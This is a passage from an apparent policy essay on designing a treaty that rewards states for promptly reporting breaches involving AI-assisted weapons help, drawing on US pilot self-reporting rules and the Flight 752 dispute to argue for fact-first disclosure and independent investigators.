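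Both arguments have merit, but they concern different conduct. Leniency can depend on prompt reporting, which outsiders can check, rather than on what officials believed. American aviation rules for pilots work roughly this way. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, and has no other recent violation, can avoid the penalty, though the regulator may still find a violation. A treaty on weapons assistance could similarly protect a state that reports within days from countermeasures or public censure, while keeping the finding of breach and the duty to compensate victims.

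Requiring a state to admit a breach before talks begin can also hinder negotiation. Iran has admitted for years that its forces shot down Flight 752 by mistake, but complains that the other states would negotiate only if it first admitted a breach. Brazil's representative on the ICAO Council agreed that such a condition does not seem compatible with genuine negotiation. Governments might disclose more under an AI reporting scheme if they were first asked for the facts about the model, the tool and the dates, and the legal argument were left until later.

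Those facts need an independent check. Iran's own accident board investigated the shooting down of Flight 752. PS752 Justice's *Chronology of Justice*, a timeline by the victims' families, reports that the ICAO Council has since changed the rules on accident investigations to deal with conflicts of interest. State A's institute would have the same conflict if it investigated its own March tests, so a treaty that rewards disclosure should require investigators from outside the institute, and preferably from outside State A.
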